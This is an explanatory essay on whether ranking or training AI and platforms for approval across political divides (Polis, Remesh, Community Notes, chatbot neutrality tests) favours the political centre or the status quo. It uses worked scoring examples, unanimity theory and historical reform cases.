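# Centrist and status-quo bias when AI is optimized for agreement across political divides

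## What a consensus target is and what its critics object to

A consensus target is a goal for training, ranking or testing a system, under which an output scores highly only if people on every side of a divide approve of it. The output can be a post in a social media feed, a proposal in an online consultation or a chatbot's answer to a question about abortion. The more common method is to count clicks or approvals regardless of who gave them, so an output can score highly with support from only one side. Supporters of consensus targets use the term "bridging" for favouring content liked by people who usually disagree and, more ambitiously, for building understanding and trust between them.

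Critics answer that approval from both sides is not a neutral standard. Some think it pulls everything towards the political centre. Others worry that it favours existing norms, leads to dull wording or silences minorities. Critics tend to raise these objections together, sometimes in a single sentence, although they concern different things.

### How the scoring works

Any such system must divide its raters into sides. Organisers can name the sides in advance, as Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) did in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, divided into Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

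Software can also infer the sides from the ratings. Polis, an open-source consultation tool that Taiwan has used in making policy, asks participants to vote on one another's short statements, then groups people who voted alike. It groups them with k-means, an old and simple clustering algorithm, according to *Opinion Groups*, an explanation by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis. *Opinion Groups* also acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to find the groups. A different clustering gives different sides, which can change the winners.

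The approval rate is the share of one side that approves of an output. If 45 of the 50 people on a side approve, the rate is 0.9. There are two main methods for combining two or more approval rates into one score.

The minimum rule takes the lowest approval rate on any side, so with two sides the score is min(p₁, p₂). Konya and colleagues used it on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, where it is called max-min agreement. The product rule, which Polis uses, multiplies the rates, p₁ × p₂. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, Polis calculates each rate by adding 1 to the number of agreeing votes and 2 to the total before dividing, so a statement with no votes starts at 1/2, and a statement with two votes, both in favour, gets 3/4 instead of 1.

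Suppose two sides of equal size judge two outputs. Output A delights one side and annoys the other, while both sides moderately like output B.

| Output | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Plain average | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The plain average is the same for both. Under the minimum rule B scores twice as high as A, and under the product rule it scores a third higher. If side 1 made up 70 per cent of the raters, an average over all people would put A well ahead, at 0.72 against 0.60, but the other two scores would not change because they don't depend on the size of each side. The Polis rule is designed this way to stop a large group from outvoting a small one, and a single small group that is united against a statement can keep that statement's score low.

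The two rules can rank outputs differently. Suppose output C has approval rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Its product, 0.45, is higher than B's, but its minimum, 0.5, is lower. This happens because extra approval from the friendlier side raises the product but doesn't change the minimum. In practice the gap may be small. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that the minimum closely tracked the product in four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria.

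People who use the minimum rule know that it is crude. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which describes a process on Remesh, criticizes the rule for ignoring the size of each group and letting the least agreeable group entirely determine the result. The paper instead offers a formula with two settings, one for how much extra weight a group gets for being less favourable than the others and one for how much its size counts. Depending on the settings, the formula can measure overall agreement among all participants, reproduce the minimum rule, or strike a compromise between the two.

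### Where consensus targets are in use

Social media feeds are the most ambitious setting for a consensus target and the least developed. *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (Axios, 2025) reports that in June 2025 X began collecting ratings for an algorithm that would identify posts liked by people with different perspectives. X recruited some of the raters from Community Notes, its fact-checking feature, which shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said the pilot ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help to "spotlight" posts.

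The United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, a consultation tool, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. In the Israeli-Palestinian project, Konya and colleagues selected statements whose lowest approval rate in any group passed a threshold. They also made a second list with the Community Notes algorithm, because the first method could exclude a statement that both Israelis and Palestinians supported. When groups are divided by age, gender and religiosity as well as nationality, a low approval rate in one subgroup, perhaps a wrongly predicted one, is enough to exclude a statement. A language model then condensed the selected statements, and the participants voted on the results. Every statement in the final set had the support of at least 84 per cent of each side.

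Language models can also write the candidate statements from the start. The best-known case is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a small group of people with differing opinions might all endorse. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) groups it with Polis and Remesh because all three search for common ground.

The newest use is in testing chatbots for political neutrality. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an answer as neutral if it reaches maximum equal approval, the highest approval that all sides can give equally. Most neutrality tests measure something else, and Stray and colleagues point to a study by Westwood and colleagues that asked people whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. They note that an answer can pass that kind of test without pleasing anybody. A refusal, for example, can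 pass because it has no slant.

Another approach rewards the political midpoint directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an automated judge rates each answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and the reward for political balance peaks at 3. A consensus target has no such midpoint, because neither the minimum rule nor the product rule refers to an output's political position. If these rules favour the centre, they must do so indirectly, through what people happen to approve of.

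### How the dispute began

Konya and colleagues trace ranking by approval across divides to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. The dispute about it began ten years later, around a proposal that the large platforms build bridging into their feeds. The full version of the proposal is Aviv Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center.

Ovadya argues that a recommendation system creates incentives for politicians and journalists as much as for ordinary users, because it decides who gets attention, and people can turn attention into money, status and power. People attend to threats and outrage, so a feed that maximizes engagement (clicks, comments, time on the site) rewards people for producing more of both. He does not think the popular remedies would help, because a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and letting users choose their own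 ranking does little to change what producers gain from division. He proposes bridging, which means rewarding content that draws positive reactions from diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. In his toy example, members of two parties react to four posts, and bridging ranks the only post that both parties like first and the most divisive one last. He does not want to push posts from the other side at people, because there is evidence that this can increase polarization.

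An earlier working paper had already drawn a reply in February 2022, Austin Clyde's *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Clyde accepts the case against engagement ranking but rejects the proposed remedy. Part of the argument concerns mini-publics, in which a diverse sample of citizens deliberates on an issue for a few days with a moderator and experts. Participants' opinions often converge, but Clyde values the exercise because they leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection, whether or not they agree. An algorithm that rewards convergence in a feed would reproduce a side effect of deliberation without the deliberation itself.

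Clyde worries more about over-optimization, in which a system pursues a score so hard that it damages what the score was meant to serve. The highest-scoring content might eliminate opposing views, "softening the discourse and silencing certain viewpoints altogether". Should climate advocates tone down alarming news to score better? Clyde thinks that extreme positions sometimes move a society forward, and that disagreement is part of democracy even when it is never resolved.

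Ovadya responded to the criticism in the May report, noting in a footnote that Clyde had read an earlier version and that some of the criticism might no longer apply. He grants that the main criticism could be right and that heavy-handed bridging might stifle democratic processes or hamper activism that a society needs. He answers that the effects will depend on the details of the design, as they do for engagement ranking. He asks for research on how to tell constructive from destructive conflict at the scale of a platform, and he wants representative panels of citizens to have a say in what the ranking rewards.

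A year later came a fuller clarification. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which should make room for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". They deny that this means bringing everyone to a "homogeneous center". They also list five common misunderstandings. Two are about bridging itself:

- It does not aim to eliminate conflict or to promote a particular viewpoint, since some forms of conflict are valuable.
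- It is more than showing people content from the other side, which can make conflict worse.

The other three are about diverse approval, their name for approval by people who would normally disagree:

- Diverse approval differs from majority approval, because what counts is who approves and not only how many.
- It requires a positive reaction and no agreement on substance. A reader can welcome an article and still think its conclusion wrong.
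- It is a promising signal of bridging with drawbacks of its own, and no complete solution.

This list does not settle Clyde's objection, because it mostly describes what designers should aim for, whereas Clyde worries about what happens when a machine maximizes the measure. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that a formal measure usually captures only a small part of the intuition behind it, and that the social consequences can be serious. Even if the people who deny that bridging means a homogeneous centre do not intend to create one, a feed that ranks by diverse approval could still produce it.

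### Five claims inside one objection

Two terms come up throughout this dispute. The Overton window is the range of positions that a public treats as acceptable at a given time. Stray and colleagues describe a measure by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that scores a chatbot's answer by how many of the perspectives inside the window it includes. The status quo is the set of arrangements, norms or opinions already in place, which persist when people don't agree on a change. For example, a country whose two sides cannot agree on whether to have a carbon tax will keep the tax if it already has one and go without if it doesn't.

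The status quo is therefore different from the political centre. It can be well to the left or right of what most people want, and a law can stay in force long after the public has come to accept the idea of repealing it. The objection that a consensus target "favours the moderate status quo" makes at least two of the five claims in the whole complaint. One is that the target favours the centre and another is that it favours existing policy, and either may be true without the other.

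1. **The target favours the political centre.** Among outputs that take a position, those near the middle score higher because they are in the middle. Calling the result balanced would not answer this charge, since moderate views are a political position too, as *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues.
2. **The target favours existing norms.** Proposals to change something score worse than proposals to leave it alone, or views outside the present Overton window never get a hearing.
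3. **The target favours uncontroversial topics.** Ovadya and Thorburn themselves raise the possibility that a bridging feed would mostly promote cat videos.
4. **The target favours bland wording.** On the same topic, and with the same position, a vague or softened text beats a plain one. Clyde's question about climate news belongs here.
5. **The target favours dominant groups over minorities and dissenters.** The losers might be an unlisted minority, a group that shares an interest but is not one of the sides the system counts. They might also be dissenters, who reject what most of their own side accepts.

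Simple examples can separate these claims. Suppose members of a parliament may trade shares, and 80 per cent of each side wants to ban it. A blunt demand for a ban scores 0.8 under the minimum rule and 0.64 under the product rule, even though it would end an existing practice and members might find the subject very controversial. A cat video at the top of a feed has no position on the political spectrum, so it would support the complaint about topics but has no bearing on the one about centrism. A chatbot might win approval from both camps by presenting a strong left-wing argument alongside a strong right-wing one, without ever saying anything moderate.

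The claim about minorities is the hardest to make precise, because it depends on who counts as a side. A small group that the system lists as a side has close to a veto under the minimum rule, but it has no such protection if its members are scattered across the sides. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, in which case a statement of that prejudice would bridge the divide between them.

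## Does the target favour the political centre?

The argument that the target favours the political centre has three premises: opinions on an issue lie along a line from left to right, people approve of an output less the further it is from their own opinion, and an output scores well only if both sides approve of it. If all three hold, the highest-scoring output will sit halfway between the sides.

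Suppose two equally large sides stand at -1 and +1 on the line, and the approval rate on each side is (1 - distance/2)². People then fully approve of their own position and reject anything two units away.

| Position of the output | Approval, side at -1 | Approval, side at +1 | Plain average | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| +0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
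| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average ranks +1 and -1 tied for first. The minimum and product rules rank the midpoint first, even though three quarters of the people on each side don't approve of it.

The shape of the approval curve determines how far the rules differ from a plain average. This curve drops steeply near a person's own position and then flattens out. If approval instead fell slowly at first, as 1 - (distance/2)², the midpoint would get 0.75 from each side and would win under the plain average too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) describes a similar effect in its comparison of language models with Swiss parties on a voting-advice questionnaire. Squaring the differences, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, may slightly inflate agreement with centrist parties. Using plain differences changed the levels of agreement by 3 to 8 percentage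 points, but the direction of the left-to-right pattern stayed the same for all 66 models.

Under the minimum rule, the midpoint scores highest whatever the shape of the approval curve, as long as approval falls with distance in the same way on both sides. Any step away from the midpoint lowers approval on the side left behind, and that side's approval sets the score. The product rule can favour a partisan position. Suppose the two sides stand at −1 and +1, and people fully approve of their own position but give 0.2 to anything one unit away and 0.1 to anything two units away. The midpoint then has a product of 0.04 and the position at +1 has 0.1, so the partisan output wins. The charge of centrism is therefore stronger against the minimum rule.

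If the right-hand side moves from +1 to +3, the midpoint moves to +1, which was that side's original position. The approval curve also has to widen to (1 - distance/4)², because otherwise no position would get any approval from both sides. The winning output is now one unit further from the people at -1, even though their views haven't changed. A side could therefore gain by taking a more extreme position, or by pretending to.

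Since neither rule depends on the size of each side, the winner would stay at the midpoint even if nine people in ten stood at -1. So "the centre" in this argument depends on how the system draws the sides and where they stand. The line itself has no fixed centre. For example, the one-line model in *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) starts from a policy "that a researcher considers centrist", which could be almost any point on the line.

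### Testing the premises

A single left-right line describes some political behaviour well. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that one dimension explains more than 83 per cent of the variation in recorded votes in the US Congress. But members of Congress vote under party discipline on a selected agenda, and the public's views on many issues do not follow the left-right line.

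The two sides may also share a hostility to the people in charge. A second axis can represent trust in the establishment, with both sides one unit from neutral, towards distrust. Consider two outputs that are both halfway between left and right. One that is as distrustful as the two sides is one unit from each, so it gets 0.25 from both under the original curve. One that is neutral about the establishment is about 1.4 units from each and gets only 0.09. The rules pull towards the middle only on the axis that divides the sides. Where the sides agree, the rules pull towards their shared opinion, which can be radical.

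The premise about distance has a different weakness, which is that people also approve of answers for being accurate or fair. Suppose that accuracy adds 0.3 to the approval rate on both sides. Under the minimum rule, an accurate output at +0.5 then scores 0.36, while an inaccurate one at the midpoint scores 0.25. If both outputs are equally accurate, the one at the midpoint still scores higher, so the strength of the pull towards the midpoint depends on how much outputs differ in quality.

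Ovadya and Thorburn describe another way to win approval without promoting centrist views. A system might show people that the other side's values are closer to their own than they expected. This changes what people believe about each other, but their political beliefs need not change.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from leaning

Community Notes, X's fact-checking feature, is a good place to test the argument because its model has separate terms for how helpful a note is and which way it leans, and because X publishes the code and ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues introduced the model in *Birdwatch* (2022), when they worked at Twitter and the feature was still called Birdwatch.

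Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. Leniency is higher for raters who call notes helpful more often than others do. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't explain. Konya and colleagues call it a "side-independent measure of agreement".

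The software infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, without labels for who is on the left or the right. As Goyal and colleagues note, the plus and minus signs are arbitrary. Reversing all of them would not change the predictions. One axis seems to be enough to capture most of the pattern in the ratings. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the prediction error on ratings not used in training fell only from 0.076 to 0.073.

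The software estimates all the terms together, choosing values that keep the prediction errors small. It also penalises large values so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme estimate. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so if shared leaning can explain a favourable rating, the model attributes most of it to leaning. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. One odd result is that an extra favourable rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can lower the note's helpfulness, as Laprevotte (2026) points out in *Needs More Ratings*.

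A simplified example shows how the separation works. The constant is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and raters have a viewpoint of -0.5 on side 1 and +0.5 on side 2. Without the penalties, the model fits four notes as follows.

| Note | Mean rating, side 1 | Mean rating, side 2 | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
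| 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.05 |

In this example, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two sides' mean ratings, minus the constant, and its viewpoint is the gap between those two means. The number of raters on each side makes no difference. If 18 of the 20 people who rated note 1 were on side 2, 90 per cent of the raters would call it helpful, but its helpfulness would still be 0.20, below the 0.40 threshold for showing a note.

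The helpfulness score is also less centrist than the minimum rule. A note with mean ratings of 0.6 from one side and 1 from the other would have the same helpfulness as note 2, which has 0.8 from both. The minimum rule would put note 2 well ahead. The penalties make this comparison less exact, mainly for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness.

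### The limit on leaning

In the version that Wojcik and colleagues described, a helpfulness score of 0.40 was enough for a note to pass. According to Laprevotte, the current core rule also requires the note's viewpoint score to lie between -0.5 and 0.5. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) paraphrase the two conditions in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* as "sufficiently helpful and not too biased".

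The model gives notes 3 and 4 the same helpfulness score, above the threshold of 0.40, but the limit excludes note 3 because the sides disagree about it too much. The limit therefore adds a preference for the centre of the rating axis. This preference is deliberate, since the model is already meant to remove leaning from the helpfulness score.

It is less clear whether the target favours the *political* centre. A note's viewpoint measures how differently the two sides receive it, and a note can divide them without proposing a policy. A note that corrects a false crime statistic might have a large viewpoint because the side that liked the statistic resents the correction. A note showing that both parties lied about a trade deal might have a viewpoint of zero. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) likewise warns against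 reading the axis as a direct measure of political ideology, because it may pick up other kinds of disagreement.

Removing the limit might not change much. Laprevotte tested an alternative rule that doesn't use a note's viewpoint. The rule compares each note with five that X had already published. Roughly, it publishes the note if raters at both ends of the axis support it at least as strongly as they supported those five, and oppose it no more strongly. In a replay of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, the rule added 35,945 notes that X had not published, and these still clustered around a viewpoint of zero. Much of the pull towards the middle of the axis therefore seems to come from requiring support at both ends. Critics of consensus targets predicted this indirect effect, although here it concerns how people receive a note rather than which policies the note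 favours.

X can also publish notes that do not meet the limit. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core scorer, 59.2 per cent of the notes that X published met both conditions. The reconstruction matches the real scorer only moderately well, and X now publishes notes through other scorers too.

In the model, a note's helpfulness describes how a rater with a viewpoint of zero would receive it, so it depends on where zero lies between the two sides. Suppose one note has a mean rating of 0.55 from side 1 and 1 from side 2, and a second note has the reverse. If zero is midway between the sides, both notes have a helpfulness of 0.475 and pass. If zero is three quarters of the way from side 1 to side 2, the note that side 2 prefers rises to about 0.59, while the other falls to about 0.36 and fails. The predicted ratings are the same in both cases, so the ratings alone can't show which zero is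 right. The model's penalties determine where zero lies, and the result depends on who rates and which notes they rate.

The difficulty in the example where one side moved to +3 also arises separately in different parts of the system. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the official ranking guide, X applies the same model to slices of the ratings divided by region and by topic. A note in the middle of one slice might lean noticeably in another. Goyal and colleagues explain that new raters also start close to zero, so the model treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a leaning.

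### Do the raters move as well?

A scoring rule can also affect raters. On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced its earlier rule, under which a note needed at least 84 per cent of its ratings to be helpful, with the new model. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. The estimated viewpoints of both notes and contributors formed two separate peaks before the change, and the peaks became less distinct afterwards. The same happened among people who were active in both periods, so newcomers cannot fully explain the shift.

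Contributors disagreed more often, and the share of negative interactions between them rose from 0.32 to 0.39. But a measure of how cleanly they split into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The study is observational, and the platform was changing in other ways at the time, so the new rule may not be the cause.

A later change gives more direct evidence of a pull towards the majority. In September 2022 the platform began giving each contributor a score that rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the smaller side of the axis then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Some of those no longer on that side had crossed to the larger one. Those who remained moved closer to zero, from an average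 distance of 0.522 to 0.413, although the margins of error are wide and overlap.

People who were rating before the change moved more than those who joined after it, which fits the explanation that they were adapting to the new score. But the pressure came from rewarding raters for matching the result, and a platform could drop that reward while keeping the consensus target. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent after the model adjusts for their leaning, even if they regularly disagree with the majority.

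The original design had a milder version of this pressure. After a first round of scoring, it discarded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 per cent of the time, then refitted the model without them. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters. The 2025 guide still describes a similar filter for the core model, but not for the separate topic models, which have too few ratings to discard any.

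### What readers thought in 2022

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues also surveyed ordinary Twitter users who were not contributors. Democrats rated the notes chosen by the new model, which takes account of viewpoints, about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods. Republicans, who had been less satisfied than Democrats, rated them about ten points more helpful.

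Balance among the volunteers who rated notes evidently did not make Democratic and Republican readers equally satisfied with them. In the April 2022 survey, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the model's notes somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. If the model had been finding the midpoint between the parties, the two figures should have been much closer.

However, notes could work without being equally popular with both parties. People who saw a note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, with no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. These results come from a small American pilot, and the April survey used only 46 notes. They are also dated, because X has since changed both the scoring and the pool of contributors.

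### Three meanings of "centrist"

People disagree partly because they use one word for different things. Suppose the left wants a minimum wage of 20 dollars an hour and the right wants 10.

- **A midpoint position** is a recommendation of 15 dollars. The argument about the line applies to this kind of output, and it is strongest when a chatbot or a consultation has to produce a single number and people judge it only by its distance from their own.
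- **An answer that presents both sides** sets out the best case for 20 dollars and the best case for 10, and recommends neither. Someone who wants 15 dollars could reasonably complain that their own view is missing.
- **A view held by people on both sides** might be that employers who withhold wages should go to prison. It is not a compromise between 10 and 20 dollars, and it could be much harsher than the present law.

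A consensus target can reward all three, but only the recommendation of 15 dollars sides with the political centre on the minimum wage. Most of the notes that X publishes add context to a post rather than taking the centre's side. People who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree that a post misquoted a statistic about it.

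## Does the target protect the status quo and current opinion?

A rule can favour the status quo without favouring the political centre. Suppose the left wants a minimum wage of 20 dollars an hour and the right wants 10, but the law sets it at 5. The midpoint of 15 dollars would triple the current minimum. A centrist would therefore want to change the law, which is more extreme than what either side wants.

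A consensus target could still protect the status quo, either because of raters' opinions or because of what happens when no proposal wins enough approval.

### Ratings taken from current opinion

Raters judge an output by what they accept at the time. A model trained on their ratings learns the Overton window of that time and keeps to it until someone retrains it on new ratings. If support for a proposal rises by three percentage points a year, a model trained on six-year-old ratings will treat it as having 45 per cent support when it has 63.

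Any target based on approval has this problem, including a plain average. Language models also absorb prevailing opinion from their training text before anyone applies a consensus target. In an opinion column, *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026), the historian Stephen Mihm argues that because models produce the most likely answer, they lean towards conventional wisdom and away from minority views, much as American television networks did in the 1950s and 1960s. He doesn't measure which views go missing, but he cites a study in which people who discussed politics with chatbots tended to moderate their own opinions. If that effect is common, models would learn the consensus, users would move towards it, and the consensus would look stronger in the next round of ratings.

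People may also rate something more highly simply because they already have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the more reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose what they already had and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

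A consensus target would not necessarily reproduce this preference. If the two groups were the target's two sides, and each choice counted as an approval, neither group's existing service would score above 6 per cent under the minimum rule. The preference would affect the winner only where both sides already have the same arrangement, as they do with most national laws.

### What a veto protects

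When a proposed law fails a vote, the old law stays. Suppose two sides are equally large and a reform needs 60 per cent approval from each. A reform backed by 95 per cent of one side and 50 per cent of the other fails, although 72.5 per cent of the population supports it. Slightly more than 40 per cent of one side, or just over a fifth of the population, can block a reform. If the sides are unequal, the smaller one can block it with an even smaller share of the population.

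Each additional side adds another veto. If each side independently has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the required level of approval, a proposal has a 64 per cent chance of passing with two sides and a 26 per cent chance with six.

Requiring enough support from both sides protects whichever law is already in force, because only proposed changes have to meet the requirement. If everyone who rejects the reform prefers the old law, the old law has the support of 5 per cent of one side and 50 per cent of the other, yet it stays in force. If the reform had been in force first, a proposal to bring back the old law would have failed too.

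A veto protects an existing arrangement that lies between the two sides' demands or exactly suits one of them. If the minimum wage were 12 dollars, for example, the left would block any cut and the right would block any rise. An extreme arrangement is vulnerable unless a side that the system counts wants to keep it. If the minimum wage were 5 dollars, both sides would approve an increase to 10.

### The case for unanimity and its critics

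The best-known defence of such vetoes is *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962). They start from external costs, which other people's choices impose on someone who has not agreed to them. Economists usually discuss external costs from private behaviour, such as pollution, but Buchanan and Tullock point out that a majority vote also creates them, because the losers have to accept the decision without compensation. Only a unanimity rule guarantees that nobody bears such costs.

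The argument depends on compensation, because unanimity would be hopeless if everyone had to benefit directly from each proposal. In their example, smoke from a factory harms its neighbours. The owners would not consent to a law that simply made them install a filter. But if the filter is worth more to the neighbours than it costs, the neighbours can pay for it through a tax and everyone can agree. The authors conclude that if no payment could satisfy both parties, the harm was "only apparent and not real".

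They don't recommend unanimity for every law. Bargaining takes more time and money as the number of people who must agree goes up. A sensible person choosing a constitution would weigh the time and money against the risk of being outvoted, and might accept majority rule for many decisions. According to The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017), critics overlook this when they say Buchanan wanted to give every person a veto over government action.

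The British political philosopher Brian Barry attacked the argument in 1965. According to Weale (2010) in *Brian Michael Barry*, Barry objected that requiring more than a majority usually entrenches the power of people with an interest in the status quo. The external costs remain but become less visible, because established groups can resist pressure for change. In the smoke example, the neighbours have to pay the factory because it was already allowed to pollute. If the law had given the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory would have had to pay them.

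Rae (1975) argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that universal consent is logically impossible, because when people disagree, even doing nothing goes against somebody's will. Requiring consent for every change also gives great weight to trivial objections. Under such a rule, Rae writes, he could keep his "twenty-seventh fur coat" even if selling it would feed someone else's sick child.

In an earlier article, *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae asks how many members of a community must agree before it adopts a policy. Suppose there are five people, each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. Under majority rule, each person dislikes the outcome 31 per cent of the time. Under unanimity, which gives everyone a veto, this rises to 47 per cent, always because a proposal they wanted has failed. Unanimity does better than majority rule only if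 an unwanted law hurts more than twice as much as the lack of a wanted one.

Barry was a socialist, but the objection also has a libertarian version. The Mises Institute quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who thought the unanimity rule put a "stamp of approval" on whatever governments already do. Buchanan's defenders deny this. In a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2013), one contributor says that Buchanan took the status quo as the starting point for analysis and attached no moral weight to it. The foreword to *The Calculus of Consent* dismisses early reviewers' claim that the approach was conservative, on the grounds that the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting. Both replies concern Buchanan's intentions and influence, whereas Barry objected to the effects of the rule once it is in force.

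The analogy with consensus targets is weakest on compensation. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to bargain until everyone gains, but raters usually judge one finished text at a time and can't offer each other anything. A system that writes its own proposals could do some of the bargaining. For the reform with 95 and 50 per cent, it might add a concession that lowers approval on the first side to 80 per cent and raises it on the second to 65, which would let the reform pass. If the system doesn't do this, a consensus target gives each side a veto without the bargaining that made Buchanan and Tullock's defence of vetoes plausible.

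### Abolition, votes for women and civil rights

A consensus target might have held back reforms that almost everyone now accepts, such as the abolition of American slavery. There are no opinion polls from the time, but the record of Congress provides some evidence. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives automatically set aside petitions against slavery, so it would not even discuss demands for abolition. When the House passed the amendment abolishing slavery in January 1865, by 119 votes to 56, the seceded states had no members there. If a consensus target had counted white Southerners as a side, their veto would have stopped the amendment.

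John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator who defended slavery, proposed a system of "concurrent majorities" that gave each major interest a veto. Rae connects the theory with the South's weakening position in federal policy during the 1840s. Calhoun wanted to do more than preserve the status quo, because he needed a way to undo existing measures, such as tariffs, as well as protection from new ones.

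Calhoun did not count enslaved people among the interests whose consent mattered. Including them would have changed the result, but not enough to produce abolition. Under both the minimum rule and the product rule, a statement supporting slavery and one supporting abolition would each have scored close to zero, the first because enslaved people disapproved and the second because slaveholders did. Under a vote with a default, slavery would have continued.

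Switzerland offers unusually good data on votes for women because it put the question to male voters in two referendums. About 67 per cent voted no in 1959, and about 66 per cent voted yes in 1971. If men and women had been the two sides and the reform had needed 60 per cent support from each, it would have failed in 1959 and could have passed in 1971, when it actually did. A simple majority of all adults could have passed it in 1959 if at least two thirds of women had supported it. But if every canton had been a side with its own veto, the reform would have failed even in 1971. Men in one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, were still refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs in 1990, when the federal court overruled them.

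The American civil rights movement is the hardest of the three cases for defenders of consensus targets, because polls show how unpopular some of its methods were. In June 1963, 60 per cent of Americans told Gallup that mass demonstrations hurt the cause of racial equality, and 27 per cent said they helped. In a poll from February 1965, after the Civil Rights Act had passed, 42 per cent thought the federal government was moving too fast in guaranteeing Black Americans the vote and service in places such as restaurants and hotels, while 25 per cent thought it wasn't moving fast enough (Pew Research Center, 2020). An output urging more demonstrations would have scored badly in 1963, even if the target had been a plain average of people's ratings.

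Martin Luther King wrote *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in April 1963, two months before the Gallup poll, in reply to eight white clergymen who had called the demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, unwise and untimely. Their statement bridged a religious divide, since they were Protestant, Catholic and Jewish, but no Black minister had signed it. King wrote that he had almost concluded that the white moderate was a greater obstacle to Black people's freedom than the Ku Klux Klan. He described the white moderate as "more devoted to 'order' than to justice" and as someone who shared the movement's goal but objected to its methods and timing.

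King also argued that disapproval did not mean the methods were wrong, because demonstrations created tension on purpose to make a city negotiate after it had refused. If he was right, an action that most raters reject can change what they will accept a few years later, and a target that uses only today's ratings does not count that change in the action's favor.

The polls partly support him. In May 1965, after police had attacked marchers in Selma, Alabama, Americans sided with the demonstrators by 48 to 21 per cent, according to Pew Research Center. The earlier polls asked different questions, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds. But evidently some Americans who disliked demonstrations in general, or thought that change was coming too fast, took the marchers' side in Selma. A consensus target in 1965 might have rewarded a report of what happened there even if it penalized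 a call for the next march.

Whether a measure has support on both sides depends on how the sides are defined, as the vote on the Civil Rights Act shows. The House of Representatives first passed it in February 1964, by 290 votes to 130. About 61 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans voted for it, so it would have met a requirement of 60 per cent support on each side if the sides were the parties. It would have fallen far short if the sides were regions, because about 90 per cent of members from outside the South supported it but only 7 per cent of those from the former Confederate states did.

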